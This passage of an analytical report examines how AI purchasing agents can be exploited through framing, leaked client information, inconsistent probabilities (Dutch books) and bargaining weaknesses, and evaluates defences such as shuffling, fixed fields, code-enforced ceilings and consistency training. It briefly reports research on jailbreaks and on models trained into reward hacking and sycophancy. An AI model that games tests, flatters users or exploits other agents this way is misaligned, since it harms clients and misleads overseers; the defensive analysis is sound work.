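For each extra dollar of assigned value, the estimate rose by $1.00 when the buyer had a description and by $0.21 when it had a confidential budget. Alavi and Nozari attribute this difference to role coherence. An agent that represents a graduate student deliberates over a $40 difference between two products, while one that represents an audiophile asks about technical specifications and doesn't object to the price. An agent given only a budget and told to keep it confidential shops like a generic customer.

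The signal remained in several checks. The slope was still 0.93 when another instance removed the client's occupation, lifestyle, possessions and finances from the transcripts. That redaction was imperfect, since the buyer still asks for something "reasonably priced" in one printed example. When the researchers instead removed all financial vocabulary from the client descriptions, the slope fell to 0.85, and the average estimate for the student at the $50 level rose to $142.

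Removing the dollar amounts from the transcripts had a larger effect. The estimates still put the six clients in the right order, but they ranged from $161 for the student to $1,390 for the audiophile. It therefore seems that an agent's shopping behavior shows roughly where its client ranks, and that the size of the estimates depends on the prices mentioned in the conversation.

The result does not show that a seller could profit from these estimates. The agents with descriptions had no spending limit, so the experiment tested whether one instance of a model could recover the researchers' labels, not whether the buyer would have refused a higher price. The labels are also debatable, since three descriptions written for the $300 level led to average estimates of $290, $386 and $480. Nobody set prices from the estimates. A seller who charged the average estimate would have asked more than the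 assigned value at all six levels, although taking a quarter off would have brought the price below that value at five of them.

Alavi and Nozari also claim that no privacy instruction can prevent this leakage. They tested this by deleting text after the conversations had ended, not by telling an agent with a description to shop neutrally. They used a single model, so the reader may have shared the buyer's associations between occupations and spending. Their argument that the effect should extend to other models rests on theories of how language models play roles.

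Even so, the leakage gives an exploiter information that the offline map lacks, because the live agent may reveal its client's circumstances by doing its job well. A confidential number leaks less through shopping style, but the other party can ask for it. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, a 2026 benchmark of loyalty in agents, includes a case in which an agent selling a car for $15,000 must hide the owner's minimum of $12,000 from a buyer who opens by asking for the lowest price it would take.

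### What bids reveal

An agent that never mentions its limit may still reveal it through its bids. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* had five models released by 2025 bargain with one another 15,000 times, and measured each buyer's concession rate, the share of the gap between its last bid and its limit that it gives up each round. The rate averaged 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.47 for o3. At those rates, if both had a limit of $100 and opened at $60, Flash would next bid about $87 and o3 about $79.

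The surplus in a deal is the gap between the two sides' reservation prices. As a buyer, Flash kept 24% of it on average, compared with 47% for o3. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost and then came down. Without a map, it took 88% of the surplus from Flash, the weaker buyer, and 68% when it bargained against itself. Flash conceded quickly but still closed fewer of the possible deals as a buyer, 86% against 98% for o3. With only five models, the study can't show that the concession rate caused these differences.

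A seller who knew a buyer's concession rate, the fraction of the gap between its first bid and its limit that it closes with its second bid, could estimate the limit from those two bids. If the bids are $60 and $87 and the rate is 0.67, the limit is 60 + 27/0.67, or about $100. The seller could conveniently measure the rate on an offline copy, but the measured rate, like a measured price, has to hold for the live agent. If the live rate were 0.47, a buyer with the same $100 limit would bid $79 second, and a seller still using 0.67 would estimate the limit at $88.

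Opening bids don't always reveal a buyer's budget. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* made every buyer start at 25% to 30% of the list price, whatever its budget, so that the seller had to learn more through further messages. But the three buyers' budgets always came from separate bands, the highest at 100% to 115% of the list price, so the trained seller could have learned that one buyer could always pay about the full price. A real seller would have to learn this from past sales or a map.

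### Whether sellers can use what they know

How much a seller gains from knowing a buyer's limit depends on how well the seller bargains. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 models bargained as both buyers and sellers with a simulated counterpart whose reservation price, urgency and bargaining stance were hidden. Because the counterpart followed fixed rules, the researchers could compute an approximately optimal strategy for comparison. When a deal was possible, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69% of the surplus. GPT-4o mini captured 19%, half as much as a simple strategy that moved 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer.

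The researchers then gave some models either the exact probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to the counterpart's hidden traits after seeing its offers and messages, or the traits themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 closed about 1% of its gap to the computed strategy when given the probabilities, and all of it when given the traits. GPT-4o mini still had 98% of its gap even when given the traits. If this carries over to sellers with offline maps, a capable seller may gain little from a map that only narrows the range of likely limits, and a weak seller may gain little even from an exact map.

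*Used Car Salesbots?* (May 2026) found that all five models it tested did worse as sellers when they knew the buyer's reservation price. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargained against copies of themselves over ten cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each round, both sides named a price at the same time, and a deal closed at the midpoint once the buyer's bid reached the seller's price. When the seller knew the buyer's exact reservation price and the buyer knew only the range of the seller's, the seller obtained 28% to 42% of the surplus. When neither side knew the other's reservation price, the same models obtained 46% to 60% as sellers. The informed sellers apparently did worse because they conceded toward the uninformed buyers' low bids.

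This changed when the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results it achieves, to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, as a seller that knew the buyer's reservation price. Two versions of the training raised the average deal price by 35% and 47% of the surplus. With the second version, the average price exceeded the buyer's reservation price, so the untrained buyer lost money on the average deal.

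## How dependence on framing becomes a source of loss

The argument that fragility protects the client assumes that an exploiter needs to know what the agent will pay. But the supplier writes part of what the agent reads, and it can benefit just by knowing that one description of the coffee machine raises the agent's limit, whether that limit is $500 or $620. The problem is worse if the agent sells as well as buys, because someone who can trade the same item with it under two descriptions can make a guaranteed profit without knowing what the item is worth.

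### One claim at two prices

Suppose a purchasing agent also hedges its client's costs by trading claims on coffee prices. One claim pays $1 if coffee costs more at the end of the year than it does today, and nothing otherwise. An agent that considers this 62% likely should be willing to buy or sell the claim at $0.62. The agent answers 0.62 when asked whether coffee "will cost more" at the end of the year, but 0.48 when asked whether coffee prices "will have risen" by then. A trader buys the claim from the agent for $0.48 under the second wording and sells it back for $0.62 under the first, so the agent loses $0.14.

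| | Claim bought from the agent at $0.48 | Claim sold to the agent at $0.62 | Trader's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee costs more | +$0.52 | −$0.38 | +$0.14 |
| Coffee does not cost more | −$0.48 | +$0.62 | +$0.14 |

The agent has broken the law of one price, which requires it to value the same thing equally under any description. The two trades form a Dutch book, so the agent loses $0.14 per claim whatever happens to coffee.

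The profit depends only on the gap between the two prices. If the client's instructions make the live agent expect cheaper coffee, both prices might fall by 0.10, to 0.52 and 0.38. The prices measured offline would then be wrong, but the gap would still be 0.14. A trader who can get both quotes before dealing doesn't need an offline copy.

Published measurements usually divide profit by the total amount staked. Here the trader stakes one claim on each side, so the gap of 0.14 counts as 0.07 per unit staked.

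### Why imitating many writers produces gaps

Dragonevskiy (2026) proves in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that a model which perfectly imitates a mixed collection of texts will have such gaps. The paper is a single-author preprint from September and has not been peer reviewed, but the proof is short enough to check by hand.

Suppose there are 200 documents about coffee prices, half from writers who say that prices will rise and half from writers who say they won't. The first group writes 57 formal documents and 43 casual ones, and the second group writes 43 formal and 57 casual. Of the 100 formal documents, 57 say that prices will rise, compared with 43 of the 100 casual ones. A model that has learned these frequencies exactly will give a 0.57 probability that prices will rise when the question is formal and 0.43 when it is casual.

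In general, if each group uses its favoured style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the model's two answers are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2. The trader buys at the lower price, sells at the higher and keeps the difference, ρ. More text or a larger model doesn't help, because the model has already learned the collection perfectly. Standard training rewards it for predicting each text in its own context and never compares its answers to the same question in two contexts.

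Dragonevskiy accepts that the model is behaving sensibly in this collection, where style is evidence about who is writing. But people questioning a deployed model choose their wording freely, so Dragonevskiy argues that the wording is not evidence about coffee.

The theorem doesn't establish how large ρ is in real training data. It also applies to a model that only imitates, while companies train their assistants further before releasing them, which might narrow or widen the gaps.

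### Gaps in small models

Dragonevskiy also measured how consistent four small instruction-tuned models were, using statements about capitals, mountain heights, river lengths, ages and invented objects. His planned test was mainly for contradictions within one question format, such as a model giving a high probability to both a statement and its negation. He had decided in advance to abandon the project if every model's median profit was below 0.05 per unit staked. The highest median was 0.024, so this condition was met.

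He then compared the probability each model gave to the same statement when it was posed as a Russian yes-or-no question and as an English true-or-false question. These profits are half the price gap, because a trader's stake covers both sides.

| Model | Mean profit per unit staked | Mean price gap | Statements with a gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.151 | 0.30 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.021 | 0.04 | 4.0% |
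| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.064 | 0.13 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.070 | 0.14 | 7.5% |

The pattern matches the theorem, since the models were nearly consistent within a format and much less consistent across formats. But Dragonevskiy found it after the planned test had failed, and he notes that matching a pattern to a theorem afterwards doesn't test the theorem. The two formats also differ in language, a bigger change than a seller would usually make to a product description.

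The largest Qwen model had almost no inconsistency on capitals or ages. On mountain heights and river lengths, the median profit from negations and paraphrases was 0.43 and 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5. Framing therefore seems to matter most where the model is unsure, just as option order matters most between options of similar value.

Some apparent gaps were measurement errors. In the first run, one Russian answer option began with the same token as the Russian word for "true". This inverted the answers, and Dragonevskiy discarded the run. An auditor who finds a large gap between two formats should first check that the software reads both correctly.

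### The largest profit a trader could guarantee

The simplest Dutch book uses two wordings of the same claim. With more claims, the contradiction can be spread over several prices that each look reasonable. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) describes a way to find the most profitable book for any set of related claims, which Andrews had proposed in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). It relies on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, which says that a set of probabilities is consistent with some probability distribution exactly when no Dutch book exists against it.

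Let p_i be the probability that the model gives to event i, and let M_ij be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. A trader stakes b_i on event i, with a negative stake meaning a bet against it. The guaranteed profit is

max over b of [ min over j of Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i) ], where Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1

The sum is the trader's profit in outcome j, the minimum is over outcomes and gives the trader's worst case, and the maximum is over the stakes the trader can choose. A computer can solve this exactly as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. The answer is also the smallest amount such that moving each probability by at most that much can make them all consistent.

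In one of their examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the next range up, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two add up to only 0.7833. The trader buys a bet on each separate range and sells one on the combined range, all priced at the model's probabilities and each paying one third of a unit if the return falls in its range. The payouts cancel in every outcome, so the trader keeps a third of 0.0334, or 0.0111. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount would remove the contradiction.

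Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers from 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The main test covered 100 combinations of a stock and a date in late 2025. In each session, the model received the stock's previous 60 daily returns and gave the probability of one of 14 events concerning the next day's return. Each event had a separate session, to imitate questions from different users.

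The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS 120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A trader would earn the second amount from a model that priced the same claim 40 points apart in two wordings. The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores (the average squared error of a forecast) ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, although the more consistent models tended to be more accurate.

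The profits measure inconsistency, and nobody could have earned them because nobody could trade at the models' prices. The study covers only short-term stock returns, and each model except GPT-OSS 120B answered each question only once.

### What widens the gaps and what closes them

Andrews and Sarkar tested how several prompt changes affected GPT-OSS 120B. They chose this model because it seemed especially consistent in early trials, so its small baseline profit isn't typical.

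In one set of tests, the question included an irrelevant note from the person asking, such as a remark that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes made the model significantly less consistent, in some cases raising the profit by an order of magnitude. The largest increases came from an optimistic note and one whose writer admitted knowing little about forecasting but guessed a probability of 70%.

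A note that mentions a guess of 70% might create a Dutch book by pulling every answer towards 70%. If a model would otherwise give 0.50 to an event and 0.50 to its opposite, and the note raises both to 0.55, the model values the two claims at 1.10 in total, although together they always pay 1. Andrews and Sarkar put the same note into every question, so their figures leave out the profit someone could make by adding the note to one question and omitting it from another.

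Relevant information didn't always make the answers more consistent. Counts of how often past returns had fallen in each range did, but a company headline made them less consistent, as did an instruction to begin with those counts and then apply judgement.

Asking about all 14 events in a single question reduced the profit almost to zero. Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five repeats. Most of this model's inconsistency is therefore a stable response to the text it receives, so a trader who found a gap could expect to find it again.

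Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared models' answers across separate conversations with their answers within a single one. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B 30 sets of questions about future events. Ten sets tested for description-dependence, which means giving different probabilities to two wordings of the same event. The other 20 tested whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 100%, and whether a less demanding event got at least as high a probability as a more demanding one.

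In separate conversations, the models broke the rules in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one of 30 cases for Gemma. These rates count every difference, however small, and the models answered at a temperature of 0.7, so part of the inconsistency may be sampling noise. Some of the paired wordings also differ slightly in meaning. For example, a court can "block" a rule temporarily without "striking it down". Neither problem explains why violations were so much rarer in a single conversation.

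### What a certain loss requires

The measurements show that models quote inconsistent prices. A client loses money for certain only if several other conditions hold.

1. **The agent meets both framings.** A trader can still make a certain profit by buying from one client's agent at $0.48 and selling to another's at $0.62. In that case each client has taken a single bet at a price its own agent accepted, and one of them will win.
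2. **The agent trades in both directions, or buys claims that exclude one another.** Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. An agent that bought both claims at those prices would pay $1.23 for a certain $1, without selling anything.
3. **The agent trades at its stated probability and in large enough amounts.** Suppose the agent buys only at 5 cents below its stated probability and sells only at 5 cents above it. The trader's profit on the coffee claim then falls from $0.14 to $0.04, and a fee of 2 cents per trade would remove it. A limit of 100 claims would cap the client's loss at $14 even without these costs.
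4. **Nothing shows the agent its earlier trades.** An agent with a ledger of its positions can see that it has sold a claim it is now about to buy back for more. The ledger has to list both claims as the same event, though, which an agent that only matches the wording might miss.

People tend to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, which gives them some protection against such losses. Economists call this the endowment effect. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports the opposite for every model it tested with neutral wording, including small open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The lowest price at which a model would sell an item was below the highest price it would pay for the same item. An agent that would sell a mug for $5 and pay $7 for an identical one loses $2 each time a trader buys the mug and sells it back. The models were answering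 hypothetical questions, so agents that trade real goods might behave differently.

The method of valuing offers can create a similar problem. Ford and colleagues found that valuing items separately and comparing offers directly sometimes favoured opposite offers. Suppose an agent would pay $30 to exchange offer B for offer A based on the item values, but $40 to exchange A for B based on a direct comparison. A trader who can influence which method the agent uses could charge for both exchanges and leave it with the offer it started with. Ford and colleagues gave the model no memory of its earlier answers, so their results don't show what an agent with a record of its exchanges would do.

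The two framings can also come one after the other. Suppose an agent prices the coffee claim at $0.48, and a trader knows that the agent will price it at $0.62 after reading a certain optimistic note. The trader buys the claim from the agent at $0.48, shows the agent the note, and sells the claim back at $0.62. New information can justify a change in price, but if the agent knows it will see the same note whatever happens to coffee, the note carries no information about coffee, and the agent's price should be the same before and after reading it.

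*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calculates the largest share of its wealth that a forecaster could lose for certain in this way. The share is D/(1 + D), where D is the distance between the current forecast and the forecast it expects to make after the update. For a yes-or-no event, D is the difference between the two probabilities, so a gap of 0.14 gives a maximum certain loss of about 12% of the agent's wealth. The paper calls inconsistency "a warning rather than a verdict" because, in its experiments with statistical models rather than trading agents, inconsistency often changed decisions, but the loss from those changes depended mainly on how accurate the forecasts were.

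### Agents that only buy

Most shopping agents don't resell what they buy, so nobody can profit by repeatedly selling them an item and buying it back. Framing harms them by steering them towards a worse product or making them pay more for the same one. If an agent will pay up to $680 for a coffee machine with one description but only $600 with another, the law of one price also fails, and a seller who uses the first description can collect up to $80 more.

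The one-offer model from the previous section shows how much this could be worth. In that model, a product costs the seller $60, the agent's limit varies around $100 with spread s, and the seller chooses the best single price. Suppose one sentence on the product page raises every limit by 13%, about what the best-seller claim was worth for GPT-4o when the products were otherwise identical.

| Spread s | Seller's profit without the sentence | Seller's profit with it | Increase |
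|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40.00 | $53.00 | 33% |
| 0.1 | $25.60 | $35.60 | 39% |
| 0.3 | $20.00 | $26.90 | 34% |
| 0.45 | $20.80 | $26.80 | 29% |

An unreliable map cuts the seller's profit roughly in half, but it barely changes the percentage gain from adding the sentence. Even a seller who knows nothing about how to set the price can benefit from the sentence. At a fixed price of $100 and s = 0.3, adding it raises the chance of a sale from 50% to 66%.

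Experiments on bargaining and auctions have also found framing effects. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) found that anchoring by the seller, which means opening with a price meant to pull the buyer's expectations towards it, significantly changed the results of simulated price negotiations.

*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested bidders from four model families in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth. The models underbid by 2.67 on average, and by 3.44 when the instructions described the payment as a loss. The paper notes that this is the opposite of what a simple theory of loss aversion predicts. An agent that underbids misses items it could have won at a good price, so this wording would benefit rival bidders rather than the seller. An exploiter therefore can't rely on framings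 that work on people and has to test them on the model itself.

### Whether responses to framing carry over

An exploiter who tests descriptions on an offline copy is relying on the live agent to respond the same way. No published study appears to have measured how framing affects a copy's choices and then compared the results with the same agent's real purchases. The available evidence is indirect, and some of it suggests that the copy's responses would carry over to the live agent.

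A shift that affects both descriptions equally cancels out when they are compared, as in the coffee claim. To estimate a sentence's effect, the supplier therefore has to allow only for instructions that change the response to that sentence, rather than for everything in the client's instructions, as it would to estimate a reservation price. Buecheler and colleagues found that the order of the sales claims they tested on GPT-4o stayed the same across four rewordings of the question. Trhlik and colleagues found that all five models they tested moved in the same direction when writing a vlog script.

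Evidence from other models is less reliable. Filbry and colleagues asked models about the same event in two wordings: the chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, and the chance that the death toll would reach four figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 3% for the first wording and 10% for the second, while Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B each gave 20% and 10%. A trader who relied on Gemma's answers to trade with Gemini, without seeing Gemini's quotes, would have bought at 10% and sold at 3%.

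The same risk applies to product pages, since the limited-stock claim that made GPT-4o more likely to choose a product made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less likely to choose it. A line of client instructions can also remove most of an effect, as Cherep and colleagues found for expert recommendations.

An exploiter can nevertheless tolerate larger errors in a framing response than in a price. Suppose a sentence raises the copy's limits by 13%, and its true effect on the live agent varies around 13% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The sentence still helps in about 90% of cases and usually costs the seller little in the rest, whereas a price that is 10% too high can lose the whole sale.

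A seller with many customers doesn't need to rely on the copy either, because it can show each version of a page to half of the agents and compare sales. If one version raises the chance of a sale from 50% to 60%, about 200 offers of each are enough to detect the difference with reasonable confidence (two standard errors). The supplier in our example has only one client, so it depends on what it learned overnight.

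### Which exploiters fragility stops

Dependence on framing has different effects depending on what the exploiter has to know and whether it controls any of the text.

| Exploiter | What it needs to know | Effect of the agent's dependence on framing |
|---|---|---|
| Seller with one final offer and no influence on the text | The agent's limit | Usually lowers its profit |
| Trader who needs several predicted choices in a row | Every choice in the sequence | Often turns its profit into a loss |
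| Seller who writes the product page | Which description raises the limit | Adds to its profit |
| Marketplace that controls position and badges | Which placements attract the agent | Makes those placements more valuable |
| Trader who can get quotes in both wordings | Nothing beyond the quotes | Creates the profit |

The supplier belongs in two of these rows because it sets the price and writes the page. In the one-offer model, it would earn $40 from an agent whose limit is known exactly and doesn't change with the description. If the limit has a spread of 0.3, the supplier earns $20, or $26.90 if it adds a sentence that raises limits by 13%. The sentence would have to raise limits by about 36% before the supplier earned more from this agent than from the consistent one.

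The price-equivalents that Buecheler and colleagues measured for GPT-4o were mostly below this level, but they came from pairs of almost identical products. In the mock shop, where the products differed, an "Overall Pick" badge was worth well above that level, by rougher estimates. A client who relies on fragility for protection is therefore assuming that the people who write the product pages and arrange the search results the agent sees can't move its limit by more than about a third.

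## Reducing an agent's dependence on framing, and the side effects

A client who doesn't want to rely on that assumption can try to make the agent less sensitive to framing. Any remedy can be judged by whether it reduces what the client loses to framing and whether it makes an offline map more accurate for outsiders. Several remedies do both, because an agent that answers the same way under every description is easier to predict.

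### Shuffling, voting and rewording

The simplest remedy is for the software around the agent to show it the options in both orders. The agent with a small position bias in an earlier example would pay up to about $900 in one order and $400 in the other. If the software buys only when the agent says yes in both orders, the limit is always $400, and sellers gain nothing by choosing the order. But the supplier can apply the same rule to its copy and predict the $400 limit without knowing which order the agent will see.

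Position may also be a smaller problem than promotional claims. In tests of language models as recommenders, *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that position changed Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only one or two points. Claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" cut shopping accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 points in every model tested.

The software can also ask the same question many times and take the majority answer. In the supplier's overnight fit with wide spreads, the agent would buy the coffee machine at $5,000 more than one time in five. A vote over 101 independent runs practically rules out that purchase. It also raises the chance of a purchase from 60% to 98% at $300 and lowers it from 44% to 13% at $900. The supplier then faces a fairly sharp limit on price, and its most profitable price is about $650.

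Taking a majority vote over repeated runs reduces random errors, but it can amplify a systematic bias such as a framing effect, because every run reads the same page. If a best-seller claim raises a product's share of choices from 50% to 60% in single runs, that product wins about 83% of majority votes over 21 runs.

Asking the agent for its price limit in several wordings before buying has a similar weakness, because the client's software can reword its own question but the seller's sentence appears in every version. The software would also have to rewrite the seller's text and act on the lowest limit it finds. An agent that would pay $680 under one description and $600 under another would then stop at $600.

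Taking the lowest limit is safer than averaging, because agreement between wordings doesn't make an answer correct. When Dragonevskiy adjusted an untrained model's probabilities until they were consistent with one another, accuracy rose from 53% to 61% for statements paired with their negations but fell from 50% to 47% for pairs of wordings of the same statement. Where wordings disagree, the model may lack the information to answer, and the software could refer the purchase to the client.

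### Fixed fields

Software can replace each product page with a short list of fields, such as price, capacity, warranty and rating. This removes the best-seller sentence. The software can also calculate the total price, so a seller can't gain by making its fees hard to add up.

In the plain product lists that Allouah and colleagues tested, the agents still favoured products with the "Overall Pick" badge and penalised those with the "Sponsored" tag. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first position, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. The software therefore has to leave out these labels and shuffle the rows. The client should also test the new format, since structured input made one model more responsive to a best-seller claim.

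Ordinary code should make the comparisons that need no judgement. In another test by Allouah and colleagues, the listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose that listing 28.7% of the time.

Fixed fields can also leave out important facts, such as that a machine takes only the manufacturer's own filters. They make an offline map more accurate too, because a supplier that knows the list of fields can give its copy nearly the same input as the live agent, without guessing what the rest of the page will look like.

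### Private prompts, new versions and ledgers

A private system prompt hides the client's instructions from outsiders, which makes their maps of the agent's preferences less accurate. It doesn't reduce the effect of a best-seller claim unless the instructions address such claims, and the agent may still reveal its client's circumstances in conversation.

The prompt can also do harm if it contains too much about the client. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave 13 models the same requests on behalf of 32 invented users, along with access to each user's profile or emails. The models chose from a fixed set of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes. The flights Claude Opus 4.8 recommended to wealthy users cost $198 more on average than those it recommended to poor users.

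Wealthy users may want better flights, so recommending them more expensive ones doesn't necessarily leave them worse off. But when users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to the wealthy and $128 to the poor. The price gap was about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Blocking access to financial information reduced flight gaps from between $92 and $198 to between −$1 and $17. Blocking other information mostly left the gaps in place, and hiding employment details increased GPT-5.5's insurance gap by 40%. A client should therefore withhold financial details from a purchasing agent unless the purchase requires them.

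Changing an agent's model version makes earlier measurements of its preferences unreliable, but only until outsiders query the new version. The change may also replace known biases with unknown ones, as the Gemini 2.5 Flash update did when it reversed that model's preference between rows.

If an agent both buys and sells, software can keep a ledger of its trades and refuse to buy the coffee claim back for more than the agent sold it for, unless the client approves. This rule can also block a sensible repurchase after real news about coffee, and it doesn't help with a single purchase. A ledger enforced by code doesn't change the model's answers, so it doesn't make the offline map better or worse. If the model reads the ledger, an outsider's copy predicts less accurately because it lacks that text.

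### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can also train the model to respond less to framing. Ordinary training doesn't compare a model's outputs across contexts, so Dragonevskiy added a penalty equal to the profit that a trader could guarantee from inconsistencies between them. For two wordings of one claim, the penalty is half the price gap. For a claim and its negation, it is half the distance between the sum of their probabilities and 1.

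The first experiment trained Qwen2.5 1.5B four times on simple facts with this penalty. The median profit from negations fell from 0.237 per unit staked to 0.003, but two of the runs became consistent by giving uninformative answers. A model can avoid the penalty by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, or extreme probabilities that agree with one another but are unrelated to the truth.

Dragonevskiy then added a calibration term that penalises the squared error of the model's probabilities on statements known to be true or false. He also weakened the trading penalty and kept the best version of the model from each run. The table shows averages over ten runs.

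| | Before training | Trained on facts only | Trained on facts with both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit from negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Mean profit from two question formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Correct on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |

Eight of the ten runs met his standard for stability, and the model lost no factual accuracy. The remaining profit between formats corresponds to an average price gap of about 8 cents on a $1 claim. Calibration alone reduced the negation profit to 0.118 but didn't reduce the profit between formats, so the trading penalty was responsible for the reduction between formats.

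The method transferred only partly to a 7-billion-parameter model. The profit from negations fell to zero and the profit between formats roughly halved, from 0.059 to 0.030. But one of the four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed the stability standard. Four later runs with adjusted settings avoided the collapse, but that is too few to show that the problem is solved. Low profits are harder to interpret at this size because the untrained model already assigned almost everything a probability near 0 or 1. The experiments covered facts and logical relations, not purchases.

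Other researchers train models to ignore irrelevant additions to a prompt. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then trained it to give the same answer when the question included a misleading cue. Training raised the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted a user's suggestion of a wrong answer from 86.0% to 89.2%. For Gemma 2 27B, the rate rose from 70.4% to 80.0%.

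The same method reduced the success rate of one set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, from 67.8% to 2.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. But on a test of harmless requests that look harmful, the share that the model answered fell from 98% to 73%. Irpan and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much. A purchasing agent, for example, might learn to ignore recall notices along with phrases it can safely ignore, such as "only a few left."

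Irpan and colleagues' method also assumes that the model answers the plain question well. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 models that they had deliberately given bad habits. The training usually reduced reward hacking, which means gaming a test instead of doing the task. But it usually increased sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, which fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

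Africa and Mani suggest that training a model to answer consistently across prompts removes faults that vary between prompts and reinforces those that don't. If so, training a shopping model to give the same answer however the client words the question could preserve its preference for best-seller claims, which GPT-4o showed across four wordings. To remove that preference, the training would also have to vary the seller's text.

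Training may also fail on wordings it didn't cover. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) compared several training methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters, testing them on types of task they hadn't seen in training. After every method, a gap of 40% to 57% of performance remained between the best and worst prompts. The simplest method, which put only one prompt format in each training batch, usually matched or beat two methods that used consistency penalties. The penalties worked on the training material, but the improvement didn't carry over to new tasks.

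*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Training a model towards the majority answer across prompt variations reportedly improved agreement and accuracy on 11 datasets, including on prompt formats left out of training. The results may be better because a new format is a smaller change than a new kind of task. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends these methods to two further parts of a model's internal processing.

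None of these studies measured whether a more consistent model's preferences are easier to measure on offline copies. We should expect them to be, since a copy's answer to one wording would predict the live agent's answers to other wordings.

### The trade-off

The one-offer model gives rough estimates of the trade-off for a product that costs the seller $60 and is always worth $100 to the client. The first three rows cover agents with no outside limit, and the last three add a ceiling enforced by code.

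| Agent | Seller's price | Chance of sale | Seller's profit | Client's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays up to $100 under every description | $100 | 100% | $40.00 | $0 |
| The same, but one sentence adds 13% | $113 | 100% | $53.00 | −$13.00 |
| Limit varies with context (spread 0.45) | $112 | 40% | $20.80 | −$4.80 |
| The same, with a $100 ceiling | $100 | 50% | $20.00 | $0 |
| Steady $100 limit, with a known $80 ceiling | $80 | 100% | $20.00 | $20.00 |
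| Steady $100 limit, with a hidden ceiling between $70 and $100 | $80 | 67% | $13.30 | $13.30 |

An agent that ignores framing can't be steered above $100, but a seller with an accurate map of its preferences still takes the whole gain. An agent that is just as easy to map and also responds to the seller's sentence is worse for its client. Sellers can find such sentences by testing. Buecheler and colleagues scored nine sentences on GPT-4o, picked the strongest and measured it again. In that second measurement, it offset a price increase 13.3 points larger than the nine sentences did on average.

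The agent whose limit varies with context earns the seller less, but its client still loses. Earlier results from this model showed that a smaller spread would help the client. But clients can't easily choose how much an agent varies, and the same randomness can make the agent pick a worse product.

### Limits outside the model

A ceiling enforced by code avoids part of this trade-off because the seller's text can't raise it and no one can learn it from an offline copy. A limit written in the prompt is less reliable. When Priyanshu and colleagues gave agents a numerical price limit, the gap between wealthy and poor users nearly disappeared for most capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

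The ceiling helps the client even if the seller knows it, as long as it is below what the product is worth to the client. If the product is worth $100 and the seller learns that the ceiling is $80, the seller charges $80 and the client still gains $20. A $100 ceiling only prevents overpayment, and a seller that discovers it can charge exactly $100.

Hiding the ceiling helps a client who doesn't know the seller's costs. Suppose the software picks a ceiling at random between $70 and $100 for each purchase. A seller who knows the range but not the number does best by charging $80, and the client gains $13.30 on average. If the seller could start at $100 and lower its price a dollar at a time, it would sell at the ceiling, which averages $85, and the client would still gain about $15. The client never pays more than $100, whereas it might with an agent whose limit varies at random.

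The drawback of a ceiling is lost deals. With a single offer, a third of purchases in this example fail although both sides could have gained, and if the product cost the seller $85, an $80 ceiling would prevent every sale. A ceiling also doesn't stop a sentence from steering the agent to a worse product priced under the ceiling.

### Competing sellers

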